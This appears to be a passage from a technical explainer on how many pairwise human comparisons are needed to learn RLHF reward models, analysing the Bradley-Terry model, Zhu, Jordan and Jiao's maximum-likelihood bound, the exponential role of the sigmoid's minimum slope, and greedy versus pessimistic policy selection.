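# Sample complexity of learning reward models from pairwise preferences, and the role of the sigmoid's minimum slope

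## How does a choice between two answers carry information about reward?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that scores how good the response is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these scores to adjust a language model until its responses score highly. To train the reward model, they collect human choices. A person sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one, and the developers fit the reward model to a large collection of these choices.

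The sample complexity of reward learning is the number of choices a developer must collect before the fitted scores come within a given error of the true ones, or before a language model tuned on them comes within a given error of the best achievable. Most of the theory assumes that the chance that a response wins is an S-shaped function, the sigmoid, of how much better it is than the other response. The sigmoid flattens when one response is much better. Guarantees on the number of comparisons usually divide by the smallest slope the sigmoid can take, which shrinks exponentially as rewards grow. A guarantee that requires a reasonable number of labels for small rewards can require billions for moderately large ones.

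### From a labelled pair to a score

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses as its main example InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained with RLHF in 2022. InstructGPT's developers drew prompts from a dataset, sampled several responses to each from existing models, and had a labeller rank them. They then fitted a reward model to the rankings and used it to fine-tune the language model. When a prompt has only two responses, ranking them amounts to choosing the preferred one.

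The reward model is usually a language model with a small alteration. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the standard recipe: take a pretrained model, remove the final part that predicts words, and put in its place a linear layer that outputs one number. Theorists simplify this further by freezing everything except the last layer. Write s for the prompt, a for the response, φ(s, a) for the list of d numbers (the features) that the frozen network computes from them, and θ for the d weights of the last layer. The reward is then linear:

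r(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a)

Zhu and colleagues hold the features φ fixed to keep the analysis simple, so only θ has to be learned. They acknowledge that InstructGPT kept training the features too.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Something has to connect the reward, which nobody observes, to the choices, which are all the developer has. The usual connection is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. Under the Bradley-Terry model, response a beats response b with probability

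P(a beats b) = e^(r(s, a)) / (e^(r(s, a)) + e^(r(s, b))) = σ(r(s, a) − r(s, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r(s, a)) turns the first form into the second. The difference r(s, a) − r(s, b) is the reward gap, Δ. The odds that a wins are e^Δ to 1, so the gap is the logarithm of the odds. A gap of 1 means that a wins about 73 times in 100.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the sigmoid from an assumption about annotators. Suppose each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's true reward and picks the response with the larger total. Each annotator's choice is deterministic, but the developer draws annotators at random. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution across annotators, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. If it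 follows a normal distribution, the result is the older Thurstone model, which uses the cumulative normal curve instead of the sigmoid. The tails of the distribution determine how quickly the curve flattens at its ends. Normal tails are thinner than logistic tails, so the Thurstone curve flattens even faster than the sigmoid.

Ranking competitors is also easier than scoring responses, because each competitor appears in many comparisons. Sun and colleagues cite a public arena that ranked 130 chatbots from more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per chatbot. In reward modelling, a response typically appears in one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores takes on the order of N log N. Using shared features removes the need to estimate a separate score for each response. With r = θ·φ, only the d weights in θ are unknown, however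 many responses there are, and the fitted model can also score responses that no one has compared.

The model is an idealisation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions, including transitive preferences, one scalar reward and no effects of individual annotators, and warns that practice often violates them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends reading the formula as a local approximation to a more complex feedback process. Sample-complexity results generally assume the formula is true, so their bounds don't include the error that arises if it is false. Collecting more comparisons does not remove that error.

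### Fitting the reward

For each labelled pair, let x be the features of the winner minus the features of the loser. The fitted gap is θ·x, and the logistic loss over n pairs is

loss(θ) = −(1/n) Σ log σ(θ·x)

The maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) is the θ that minimizes the loss, and so makes the observed choices most probable. Finding it is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. Zhu and colleagues consider only θ with norm at most B. Without a bound, the loss may have no minimum. If some θ ranks every pair in the data correctly, scaling it up always lowers the loss further.

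The derivatives of the loss show how much each pair contributes. If u is the fitted gap for a pair, positive when the model scores the preferred response higher, then the first derivative of the loss −log σ(u) is −(1 − σ(u)). Its size is one half when the two scores are equal, close to 0 when the preferred response scores much higher, and close to 1 when it scores much lower. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes gradients as largest for pairs with similar scores, which is true only among pairs the model already ranks correctly. The second derivative is σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), which is the same whichever response won. It measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and Zhu and colleagues' bound on the error of the MLE depends on the smallest value this derivative can take.

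### What the choices leave open

Adding 7 to the rewards of both responses does not change the gap between them. The added amount can differ between prompts, because annotators normally compare two responses to the same prompt. So r(s, a) and r(s, a) + c(s) predict the same choices for any function c, and no amount of such data can distinguish them. Zhu and colleagues give a small example in which two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature cancels in the difference, so its weight never affects the choice.

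Comparisons give no information about the reward of one response taken alone, so theorists set a baseline by convention. When every item has its own score, *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires the scores to sum to zero, and Zhu and colleagues put the same constraint on the entries of θ. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) use an algorithm that evaluates a policy (a rule for choosing responses) by its reward minus the reward of a reference policy.

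The zero of the reward scale is arbitrary, but the unit is not, because a gap of 1 means odds of e to 1. Some practitioners divide all rewards by a temperature before applying the sigmoid, in which case doubling both the temperature and the rewards leaves every probability unchanged. Theoretical work usually sets the temperature to 1, so the size of a reward gap measures how consistently people choose. Almost everyone agrees on pairs with large gaps, such as a correct and an incorrect answer to a question with one solution.

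A linear reward θ·φ also stays the same if every feature vector φ is multiplied by 10 and θ is divided by 10. If L is the largest norm of any feature vector and B is the largest allowed norm of θ, this rescaling turns L into 10L and B into B/10, so the product LB doesn't change. *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes, 2021) uses this rescaling to assume that all its vectors have norm at most 1, noting that the norm of the parameter changes to compensate. A paper with no L in its bounds has usually moved it into the parameter norm. Neither norm means much alone, so exponential factors in this literature should depend only on LB.

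### The slope of the sigmoid

Differentiating σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) gives

σ'(z) = e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z))² = [1/(1 + e^(−z))] · [e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z))] = σ(z)(1 − σ(z))

The slope is the probability of winning times the probability of losing. Dividing the top and bottom of the second expression by e^(−z) gives σ'(z) = 1/(2 + e^z + e^(−z)). The slope is therefore the same for z and −z, has its maximum of 1/4 at a tie (z = 0), and falls off like e^(−|z|) for large |z|.

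| Reward gap Δ | Probability that the better response wins | Slope σ'(Δ) | Inverse slope 1/σ'(Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 | 150 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 22,000 |

Raising the reward gap from 0 to 1 increases the probability of winning from 0.5 to 0.73, but raising it from 10 to 11 increases the probability by only about 0.00003. This flattening, called saturation, affects learning because when the true reward and the current estimate both put one response far ahead, both predict a win with probability near 1, even if they disagree widely about the size of the gap (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*).

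Let R be the largest reward gap that can occur. For linear rewards the difference between two feature vectors has norm at most 2L, so R is at most 2LB. The slope shrinks as the gap grows, so the smallest slope over all allowed gaps is the slope at R:

γ = σ'(R) = 1/(2 + e^R + e^(−R))

The inverse of γ, κ = 1/γ, is roughly e^R when R is more than about 3. Most of the theory of learning rewards from comparisons can be read as an account of where γ or κ appears, and to what power.

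Papers in this literature use the same letters for different quantities, and some bound rewards while others bound gaps. Zhang and colleagues take rewards between −B and B, which allows gaps up to 2B, so the exponent doubles. Rewards between 0 and R_max, as in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024), allow gaps only up to R_max. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) centres the range on zero and has the same largest gap. Abeille and colleagues and *Eluder dimension* (2026), a paper on measuring the complexity of function classes, both use S for the bound on the norm of the parameter.

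| Source | What the source bounds | Largest gap R | κ, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | feature norm by L, parameter norm by B | 2LB | e^(2LB) |
| Zhan and colleagues | rewards in [0, r_max] | r_max | e^(r_max) |
| Xie and colleagues | total reward in [0, R_max] | R_max | e^(R_max) |
| Chen and colleagues | rewards in [−R_max/2, R_max/2] | R_max | e^(R_max) |
| Zhang and colleagues | rewards in [−B, B] | 2B | e^(2B) |
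| Abeille and colleagues | parameter norm by S, vectors of norm at most 1 | S | e^S |

The row for Abeille and colleagues has no factor of 2 because their learner tries one action at a time and sees a yes or a no, so a single action vector takes the place of the feature difference x. In the main lemma of Zhu and colleagues, γ has LB in the exponent, but the proof uses 2LB, which is the correct value for a difference of two feature vectors.

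The exponent doubles again when a bound on the error is converted into a number of comparisons. If the error shrinks like κ/√n, reaching a given error takes a number of comparisons proportional to κ². This is why Zhan and colleagues quote the result of Zhu and colleagues with a factor of e^(4LB) in the number of comparisons. One factor of 2 in the exponent comes from the reward gap and the other from squaring κ. (Zhan and colleagues write the feature norm as R, so their exponent is 4BR.) Similarly, the factor e^(2R_max) in the theorem of Xie and colleagues multiplies an error, so the number of comparisons grows like e^(4R_max).

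### Predicting choices, estimating rewards, choosing a policy

A developer may want a reward model for different purposes, and saturation does not hurt them equally.

Predicting choices is the easiest task. The target is the probability σ(Δ), and a flat sigmoid helps because errors in the reward gap Δ then barely change that probability. If the true gap is 10 and the model estimates 8, the predicted probability is off by only 0.0003. The main theorem of Sun and colleagues on neural reward models gives this kind of guarantee, since it bounds a distance between the true and predicted probabilities. Accuracy on held-out pairs is an even weaker test, because doubling every reward doesn't change it.

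Estimating rewards means inverting the sigmoid to get the gap Δ = log(p/(1 − p)) from a probability p. The derivative of this inverse is 1/σ'(Δ), so a small error in the probability becomes an error in the gap about 1/σ'(Δ) times as large. Chen and colleagues trace the exponential factor in earlier analyses to this division by the slope. If a developer knows the probability to within 0.001, they know the gap to within 0.004 at a tie and to within about 0.15 at a true gap of 5. At a true gap of 10, every value from about 6.9 upwards is consistent with what they know.

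The usual purpose of a reward model, though, is to choose a good policy. Success is then measured by suboptimality, the expected true reward of the best policy minus that of the learned one. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) treats choosing a good policy as a separate problem from identifying which reward the data determine. On one view, choosing a policy should be the easier problem. Sun and colleagues point out that picking the best response to a prompt requires only ranking the responses correctly. Any increasing transformation of the true reward, such as a response's probability of winning, would therefore work as well as the reward itself.

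The argument is correct about exact rewards, but mistakes in an estimated order can lose a lot of reward. Take a poor response c, a response a that is 10 units better than c, and a response b that is 11 units better. Against c, both a and b win more than 99.99% of the time, and their win rates differ by about 0.00003. A learner that has seen each of them only against c can easily rank a above b, and the resulting policy loses one unit of reward on that prompt. Suboptimality is measured in reward, but comparisons give information about win probabilities, so a guarantee for the policy has to convert errors in probability into errors in reward. How much this conversion magnifies the errors depends on which pairs are compared. It magnifies them much less when a and b are compared directly, because b wins 73% of the time and the sigmoid is still steep there.

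## How many comparisons does maximum likelihood need, and where does the slope enter?

The simplest guarantee for the MLE covers a linear reward and a dataset collected in advance. Zhu and colleagues prove it in about a page, and later papers reuse both the result and the proof. The sigmoid's slope enters the proof at one step, which is the only source of the factor of κ in the final bound.

### The bound

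Let θ* be the true weights, θ̂ the MLE, and v = θ̂ − θ* the error. For a pair with feature difference x, the fitted reward gap differs from the true gap by v·x. The data covariance Σ is the average of x xᵀ over the n pairs in the dataset, so vᵀΣv is the average of (v·x)². Its square root, ‖v‖_Σ, is the root-mean-square error of the fitted gaps on those pairs.

Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues bounds a slightly larger quantity, which uses Σ + λI in place of Σ, where I is the identity matrix. For any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

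‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ C · sqrt( (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB² )

Here C is a universal constant, d is the number of weights, and γ is the minimum slope. If the data cover every direction in feature space, λ can be 0. The bound then says that the root-mean-square gap error is at most Cκ·sqrt((d + log(1/δ))/n). To bring this error down to ε, it is enough to collect

n = C²κ²(d + log(1/δ))/ε²

comparisons. The dependence on d is mild, since doubling the number of weights at most doubles the number of labels. Certainty is cheap too: cutting the chance of failure from 1 in 20 to 1 in a million raises log(1/δ) only from 3 to 14. The expensive factor is κ², which grows like e^(2R).

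### Step 1: the loss curves by at least γ

For the proof, we fix an order for each pair. Let x be the features of the first response minus those of the second, and let y be 1 if the first response wins and 0 otherwise. Swapping the order changes the sign of x, which leaves x xᵀ and Σ unchanged.

Differentiating the loss twice gives its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives:

H(θ) = average over the dataset of σ'(θ·x) x xᵀ

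H(θ) does not depend on the labels. If θ has norm at most B, then the fitted gap θ·x lies between −2LB and 2LB, because x has norm at most 2L. Every slope in the average is then at least γ, so vᵀH(θ)v ≥ γ·vᵀΣv for every v and every such θ. This property is called strong convexity.

Now expand the loss around the truth. Let g be the gradient of the loss at θ*. Taylor's theorem gives some point θ' on the line between θ* and θ̂ with

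loss(θ̂) − loss(θ*) − g·v = ½ vᵀH(θ')v ≥ (γ/2)‖v‖²_Σ

A wrong estimate raises the expected loss by at least γ/2 times its squared gap error, so when γ is tiny, the increase can be tiny too. Suppose that two responses are tied and the model estimates a gap of 2. Its expected loss per comparison is then about 0.43 higher than it would be with the correct gap. If the true gap is 10 and the model estimates 8, the expected loss is only about 0.0002 higher. The gap is off by 2 in both cases, but the increase in loss is about two thousand times smaller in the second, which makes the error much harder to detect from the data.

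### Step 2: the gradient at the truth is small

If the dataset were infinite, the loss would have its minimum at θ* and the gradient there would be zero. With n comparisons it is

g = −(average over the dataset of (y − σ(θ*·x)) x)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, y equals 1 with probability σ(θ*·x), so each residual y − σ(θ*·x) has mean zero. The gradient at θ* is an average of these independent residuals, each multiplied by its x, so it shrinks like 1/√n.

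The dimension d comes from measuring g in the norm that matches Σ. Assume for now that Σ is invertible. The variance of a residual is σ(θ*·x)(1 − σ(θ*·x)), which is at most 1/4. The average of xᵀΣ⁻¹x over the dataset is exactly d, because it equals the trace of Σ⁻¹Σ. Together these give

expected value of ‖g‖² in the Σ⁻¹ norm ≤ d/(4n)

Zhu and colleagues then apply a tail inequality for quadratic forms, which adds the log(1/δ) term and turns the statement about the average into one that holds with high probability.

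The variance of a residual is the slope σ'(θ*·x), so a pair on the flat part of the sigmoid adds little information but also little noise. The proof uses only the fact that a residual is never larger than 1, which makes its bound looser. Analyses that keep the slope of each comparison avoid some of this looseness.

### Step 3: divide by γ

The MLE minimizes the loss over the ball, and θ* is in the ball, so loss(θ̂) ≤ loss(θ*). Putting this into the inequality from the first step gives

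(γ/2)‖v‖²_Σ ≤ −g·v ≤ ‖g‖_(Σ⁻¹) · ‖v‖_Σ

where the second inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz. Cancelling one factor of ‖v‖_Σ leaves

‖v‖_Σ ≤ (2/γ)·‖g‖_(Σ⁻¹)

The slope enters when the gradient is divided by the minimum slope γ, which multiplies it by κ = 1/γ. The gradient itself is of order sqrt(d/n) whether rewards are large or small.

The published proof omits the factor of ½ from Taylor's theorem, which does no harm because C can absorb it. If we keep the ½ and also use the fact that each residual ranges over an interval of length 1, the two adjustments cancel and the constant becomes explicit:

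‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ κ · sqrt( (d + 2·sqrt(d·log(1/δ)) + 2·log(1/δ))/n )

For a reward with 100 weights, a 5% chance of failure and a target gap error of 0.5, about 562κ² comparisons suffice. That is 51,000 comparisons if gaps are at most 2, and 273 billion if they are at most 10.

The true gap and the fitted gap both lie between −R and R, so the error can't exceed 2R, even with no data. For R = 10 and the same 100 weights, the lemma guarantees an error below 20 only when the dataset has more than about 170 million comparisons.

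### Why the slope at the truth is not enough

The first step of the proof uses the curvature at θ', which lies somewhere between the truth and the estimate. At that stage the estimate could be anywhere in the ball, so we cannot replace γ by the smallest slope at the true gaps. If we could, κ would be near 4 when annotators mostly compared close calls, and the problem would disappear.

This can happen in small samples. Suppose two responses are exactly tied, five annotators compare them, and the ball allows gaps of up to 10. All five annotators agree with probability 1/16. The MLE then puts the gap at the limit, so the error is 10. The slope at the true gap is 1/4, its maximum. If we replace γ with 1/4 in the explicit bound and set δ = 1/17, the bound implies that the chance of an error of 5.7 or more is at most 1 in 17, but the actual chance is at least 1 in 16.

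With more data, such accidents become rare and the estimate settles near the true value, so the relevant slope is the one there. Lemma 3.1 instead uses the worst slope in the ball at every sample size.

The proof uses the slope only for the feature differences in the dataset. If the longest of these has norm D < 2L, γ can be raised from σ'(2LB) to σ'(DB). A dataset that pairs responses with similar features therefore has a smaller κ, but also a smaller Σ.

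### What λ does

The comparisons may carry no information about some directions in feature space. In the earlier example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0), the first feature cancels, so Σ has a zero eigenvalue in that direction. The error in the first weight could be very large without changing ‖v‖_Σ, and the second step of the proof fails because Σ has no inverse.

Adding λI solves both problems. Add (γ/2)λ‖v‖² to each side of the main inequality. Since θ* and θ̂ both have norm at most B, their difference has norm at most 2B, so the added term on the right is at most 2γλB². Writing u for ‖v‖_(Σ+λI), and measuring g in the matching norm, the inequality becomes

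u² ≤ (2/γ)‖g‖·u + 4λB²

which implies u ≤ (2/γ)‖g‖ + 2B√λ. Up to constants, this is the lemma.

The λB² term accounts for directions that nobody compared. Along such a direction, the lemma's upper bound on the error is at least CB, which is hardly better than knowing that both vectors are in the ball. No analysis could do much better without data. Zhu and colleagues recommend λ = (d + log(1/δ))/(B²γ²n), which makes the two terms under the square root equal. They also note that λ can be 0 if Σ is invertible, or if every allowed θ is orthogonal to the directions that Σ misses. In this lemma, λ is used only in the analysis, and the MLE minimizes the ordinary logistic loss over the ball with no penalty term.

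### Is the exponent LB or 2LB?

The statement of Lemma 3.1 has LB in the exponent of γ, but its proof uses 2LB. Zhu and colleagues also use 2LB in Theorem 4.2, on splitting rankings into pairs, and in their theorem on nonlinear rewards.

An example with two features confirms that the proof is right. If θ* is B(1, −1)/√2 and the two responses have feature vectors L(1, −1)/√2 and −L(1, −1)/√2, their rewards are LB and −LB, so the gap is 2LB. This example meets all of the paper's assumptions, including that the entries of θ* sum to zero.

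The smaller exponent is correct in special cases. If the feature vectors of any two responses are at most 60 degrees apart, their difference has norm at most L and the gap is at most LB. If all features are non-negative, the vectors are at most 90 degrees apart and the gap is at most √2·LB. Neither condition is part of the lemma.

The difference is large because the number of comparisons depends on 1/γ². In the table, L = 1. The last column applies the explicit bound above, with the correct exponent, to 100 weights, a 5% chance of failure and a gap error of 0.5.

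| B | 1/γ² with exponent LB | 1/γ² with exponent 2LB | Comparisons that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 91 | 51,000 |
| 2 | 91 | 3,200 | 1.8 million |
| 3 | 490 | 164,000 | 92 million |
| 5 | 22,600 | 485 million | 273 billion |

At B = 5, using the exponent from the statement underestimates the number of comparisons needed for the guarantee by a factor of about 21,000. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025), which studies annotators from groups with different preferences, still uses the smaller exponent, restating the lemma for each group with LB in the exponent.

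The printed bound in Lemma 3.1 may be closer to the truth than the bound its proof supports. Large-sample theory for the MLE uses the actual variance of the residuals and gives an error of at most about sqrt(κd/n), with √κ where the proof gives κ. When R = 2LB, √κ is roughly e^(LB), the factor in the printed lemma. But the large-sample result holds only once n is large enough, and the proof of Lemma 3.1 doesn't establish it.

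Some papers avoid the dependence on the slope by assuming small rewards. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so the slope is at least 1/(2e), about 0.18, and absorbs the factor into a constant. This is valid, but it is a strong assumption about people, because it implies that they prefer the best possible response to the worst at most 73% of the time.

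### The older bound for items without features

Lemma 3.1 generalizes a ranking result from *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2016). That paper considers d items, each with an unknown score between −B and B, so two scores differ by at most 2B. In the notation of linear rewards, the weights are the scores, and item j's feature vector has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The model covers any symmetric S-shaped curve whose logarithm is sufficiently concave, including the sigmoid and Thurstone's normal curve.

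In this setting Σ describes a graph whose nodes are the items and whose edges join items that someone compared. If the graph is connected and the scores sum to zero, the data determine every score and λ can be 0. If each response in an RLHF dataset appears in only one comparison, the graph is a set of separate pairs, so this older theorem does not apply.

The shape of the graph affects the error in the scores themselves, but not the error in the score gaps between compared items. If annotators compare every item with every other, the squared error summed over all the scores is of order d²/n. If they compare items only in a chain, each with the next, it is at least of order d³/n. A star, where every item is compared with one central item, does as well as the complete graph, but this result treats the slope as a constant. When the central item is much worse than the rest, every comparison in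 the star is saturated, as in the earlier example where two good responses were each compared only with a poor one.

Shah and colleagues treat B, and everything that depends on it, as fixed. They describe their upper and lower bounds as matching up to constant factors, which is true of the dependence on d and n but far from true of the dependence on the slope. For the sigmoid, their upper bound on the squared gap error is a constant times κ⁴d/(16n), and their lower bound is a constant times 4d/(κn). The ratio between the two is of order κ⁵. It is above 1,000 at B = 1 and nearly 10²⁰ at B = 5. The lower bound even falls as rewards grow, although the same paper proves that the worst-case error goes to infinity if B has no limit. Zhu and colleagues say that a similar lower-bound argument shows their lemma to be optimal. A lower bound of this form supports that claim for d and n, but not for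 the factor of κ.

The upper bound from Shah and colleagues has κ⁴ where Lemma 3.1 has κ² (for squared error) because the two proofs treat the residuals differently. Shah and colleagues cover general curves F, so they have to bound the ratio F'/(F(1 − F)). They divide the largest possible numerator by the smallest possible denominator, which gives κ/4 for the sigmoid. But the sigmoid satisfies F' = F(1 − F), so the ratio is 1 everywhere. Zhu and colleagues work with the sigmoid directly and avoid the extra factor of κ².

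The journal version of the older paper is the better one to use because it corrects the first theorem of the 2015 preprint, which gives the expected error with too small a power of these constants. The journal version also has a mistake, in a numerical example for B = 1, where it gives the curvature as 0.25, the slope at a tie. By the paper's definition, the curvature should be the slope at a gap of 2, about 0.105.

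The simulations don't settle the slope's role either, because they set B = 1, so no gap between two scores exceeds 2. They use the Thurstone model and confirm that the error grows like d² and shrinks like 1/n. Lee and Courtade later improved the lower bounds in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons* and proved one direction of a conjecture by Shah and colleagues about how the error depends on the graph.

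### Rewards that are not linear

Developers usually train the whole network, so the reward isn't linear in its parameters. Zhu and colleagues extend their lemma to smooth nonlinear rewards by replacing x with the gradient of the reward gap, but the resulting error bound no longer goes to zero as n grows.

When the fitted gap is a nonlinear function of θ, the Hessian has a second part, the average of the residuals multiplied by the gap's second derivatives, which can be negative and cancel some of the useful curvature. Zhu and colleagues bound this part using only the fact that residuals are at most 1 in size. Their bound therefore has a term under the square root that does not depend on n, so more data cannot remove it. Part of that term is divided by γ, which makes it exponentially large when rewards are large. They leave open the problem of finding a bound that vanishes as n grows.

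Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, solve this problem under extra conditions. Their main observation is that residuals have mean zero at the true parameters, so the troublesome average shrinks like 1/√n there. If the second derivatives of the reward change smoothly, the average at other parameters differs from its value at the true parameters by at most an amount proportional to the distance between them. They plot the average in a toy problem with two parameters, and it shrinks at a rate of about 1/√n.

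The error u then satisfies a quadratic inequality,

a₂u² − a₁u + a₀ ≥ 0

where a₀ is of order sqrt(d/n), a₁ approaches γ as n grows (with λ = 0), and a₂ measures how far the reward is from linear. The inequality allows u to be below the smaller root or above the larger one. The smaller root is about a₀/a₁, or κ·sqrt(d/n), and it goes to zero. To rule out the larger root, the theorem requires B to be small enough that an error of that size would not fit in the ball.

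The slope factor still multiplies the main term exactly as in the linear case, and it also limits which rewards the theorem covers. Let G bound the norm of the reward's gradient and M bound each entry of its matrix of second derivatives. The definitions in the theorem imply that BM must be less than 2γG/d². For a network with 84 parameters, the size that Guoxi Chen and colleagues use in their experiment, BM must be below G/14,000 even if γ has its largest possible value of 1/4. If gaps can reach 10, the limit is about 5,500 times lower. A reward that meets this condition is very nearly linear over the whole ball. The theorem shows that the leftover term was not inevitable, but it has little bearing on realistic neural networks.

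For linear rewards, the improvement is smaller than the title suggests. Guoxi Chen and colleagues compare the two bounds at a fixed positive λ, where the older bound's λB² term does not shrink as n grows. But Zhu and colleagues already allow λ to shrink with n, or to be 0 when Σ is invertible, and the new bound requires an invertible Σ anyway. The new bound adds only an explicit constant in place of C.

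A second theorem evaluates the gradients at the learned parameters instead of the unknown true ones, so a developer can compute Σ from the fitted model and see which directions the data cover poorly. The paper therefore proposes choosing new comparisons that raise the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. In a test on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with preferences that came from the simulator's own reward, a model trained on 100 comparisons predicted 73% of preferences correctly. Collecting 50 more trajectories at random raised this to 77%, while collecting 50 by this rule raised it to 96%. This is one small task, but the large difference shows how much data coverage can matter. The rule doesn't account for saturation, so two pairs with the same difference in gradients count equally, even if one is a tie and the other has a reward gap of 10.

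## How does an error in reward become a worse policy?

The bound on the MLE limits the average error of the fitted gaps on the pairs that annotators compared. A policy can pick responses that annotators rarely saw, so a small average error on the data does not guarantee a good policy unless the data also satisfy a coverage condition.

Take a single prompt and the greedy policy, which picks the response â with the highest fitted reward r̂. If a* is the truly best response and r* the true reward, the loss is

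r*(a*) − r*(â) = [r*(a*) − r̂(a*)] + [r̂(a*) − r̂(â)] + [r̂(â) − r*(â)]

The middle bracket is at most zero, because â has the highest fitted reward. The loss is therefore at most the amount by which the model underrates a* plus the amount by which it overrates â. Greedy selection tends to pick overrated responses, so one badly overrated response can produce a poor policy even if the model scores all the others accurately.

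For linear rewards, the two remaining brackets add up to (θ* − θ̂)·(φ(a*) − φ(â)), and Cauchy-Schwarz gives

loss ≤ ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ · ‖φ(a*) − φ(â)‖_(Σ⁻¹)

Lemma 3.1 bounds the estimation error ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ, and that bound contains κ. The other factor, ‖x‖_(Σ⁻¹) for a feature difference x, measures coverage. It is the square root of xᵀΣ⁻¹x, which is large when few comparisons point in the direction of x. If a fraction p of the pairs have exactly the difference x, this factor is at most 1/√p, and the bound on the loss shrinks like 1/√(pn), as if only the pn relevant comparisons counted. The coverage factor doesn't contain the slope because it depends on which pairs annotators saw, not on how they answered.

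We can't know in advance which response the greedy policy will pick, so a guarantee for it must hold even if it picks the one the data covers worst. For more general rewards, *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a bound of this kind, in which the greedy policy's loss depends on the largest error over all the responses it might choose.

### A greedy policy that more data does not fix

Theorem 3.9 of Zhu and colleagues shows that this worst case can happen with one prompt and four responses. The true weights are θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9), and the third feature is always zero, included only so that the weights can sum to zero. Annotators compare a₁ with a₂ in n − 1 of the n pairs and a₂ with a₃ in the other.

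| Response | Features φ | True reward | ‖φ‖_(Σ⁻¹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | about √n |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | √n |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | about 1 |

The first weight, θ₁, affects only the single comparison of a₂ with a₃. Although a₃ is the better response, a₂ wins with probability σ(−1), about 0.27. When that happens, raising θ₁ always makes the data more probable, so only the norm bound B = 2 limits θ₁ in the MLE. For large n, the estimate is near 1.4, although the true value is −1. The fitted model then ranks a₁ and a₂ above a₃ and a₄, so the greedy policy picks one of the two bad responses and loses at least 1. Its expected loss is about 0.27 for large n, and the theorem's lower bound is 0.1 for every n > 1.

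The root-mean-square gap error still goes to zero, as Lemma 3.1 guarantees, because the one gap that is wrong by 2.4 has a weight of only 1/n in the average. Zhu and colleagues simulated the example with n from 10 to 500 and found that the estimation error shrank while the greedy policy stayed bad.

The greedy policy fails because its choice depends on a single noisy label, not because the sigmoid saturates. The two compared gaps are 0.1 and 1 in size, where the sigmoid's slopes are 0.249 and 0.197, close to the maximum of 0.25.

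### Pessimistic MLE

As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues propose judging each policy by the lowest reward that the data allow. Their algorithm, pessimistic MLE, has three steps after the ordinary MLE.

1. Build a confidence set containing every θ in the ball with ‖θ − θ̂‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ f, where f is the right-hand side of Lemma 3.1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true θ* is in this set.
2. For each policy π, find its worst-case value over the set. Let w(π) be the average feature vector of the responses that π picks, minus a fixed reference vector v. The worst-case value Ĵ(π) is the smallest θ·w(π) over the set.
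3. Output the policy with the highest Ĵ(π).

The minimum in the second step has a closed form if we ignore the requirement that θ stay in the ball:

Ĵ(π) = θ̂·w(π) − f·‖w(π)‖_((Σ+λI)⁻¹)

This is the fitted value minus a penalty for poor coverage. Ignoring the ball makes Ĵ slightly more pessimistic, but the guarantee below holds either way.

In the four-response example, with v = 0, f shrinks like 1/√n. The penalties on a₁ and a₂ are f times roughly √n, so they don't shrink as n grows. With the explicit bound from the previous section and a 5% chance of failure, these penalties are about 26, far above any reward possible within the ball. The penalty on a₃ is zero, and the penalty on a₄ goes to zero. The algorithm therefore never picks a₁ or a₂, and it picks a₄ once n is large enough for f to fall below the fitted reward of about 0.1. The theorem bounds the algorithm's loss by a constant times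 log(1/δ)/√n.

Pessimism is not always better than greed, though. If the true weights were (1, 0.1, −1.1) and the comparisons stayed the same, a₁ would be the best response. Pessimistic MLE would still avoid a₁ and a₂, and so lose at least 1 for every n. The greedy policy would go wrong only when a₃ wins the single comparison, which happens about 27% of the time. The case for pessimism depends on the data covering the good responses, which is plausible if a competent model wrote the responses in the data.

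### From estimation error to suboptimality

Theorem 3.2 makes this precise. Write J(π) for the true value of π after subtracting θ*·v, which lowers every policy's value by the same amount. Then

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

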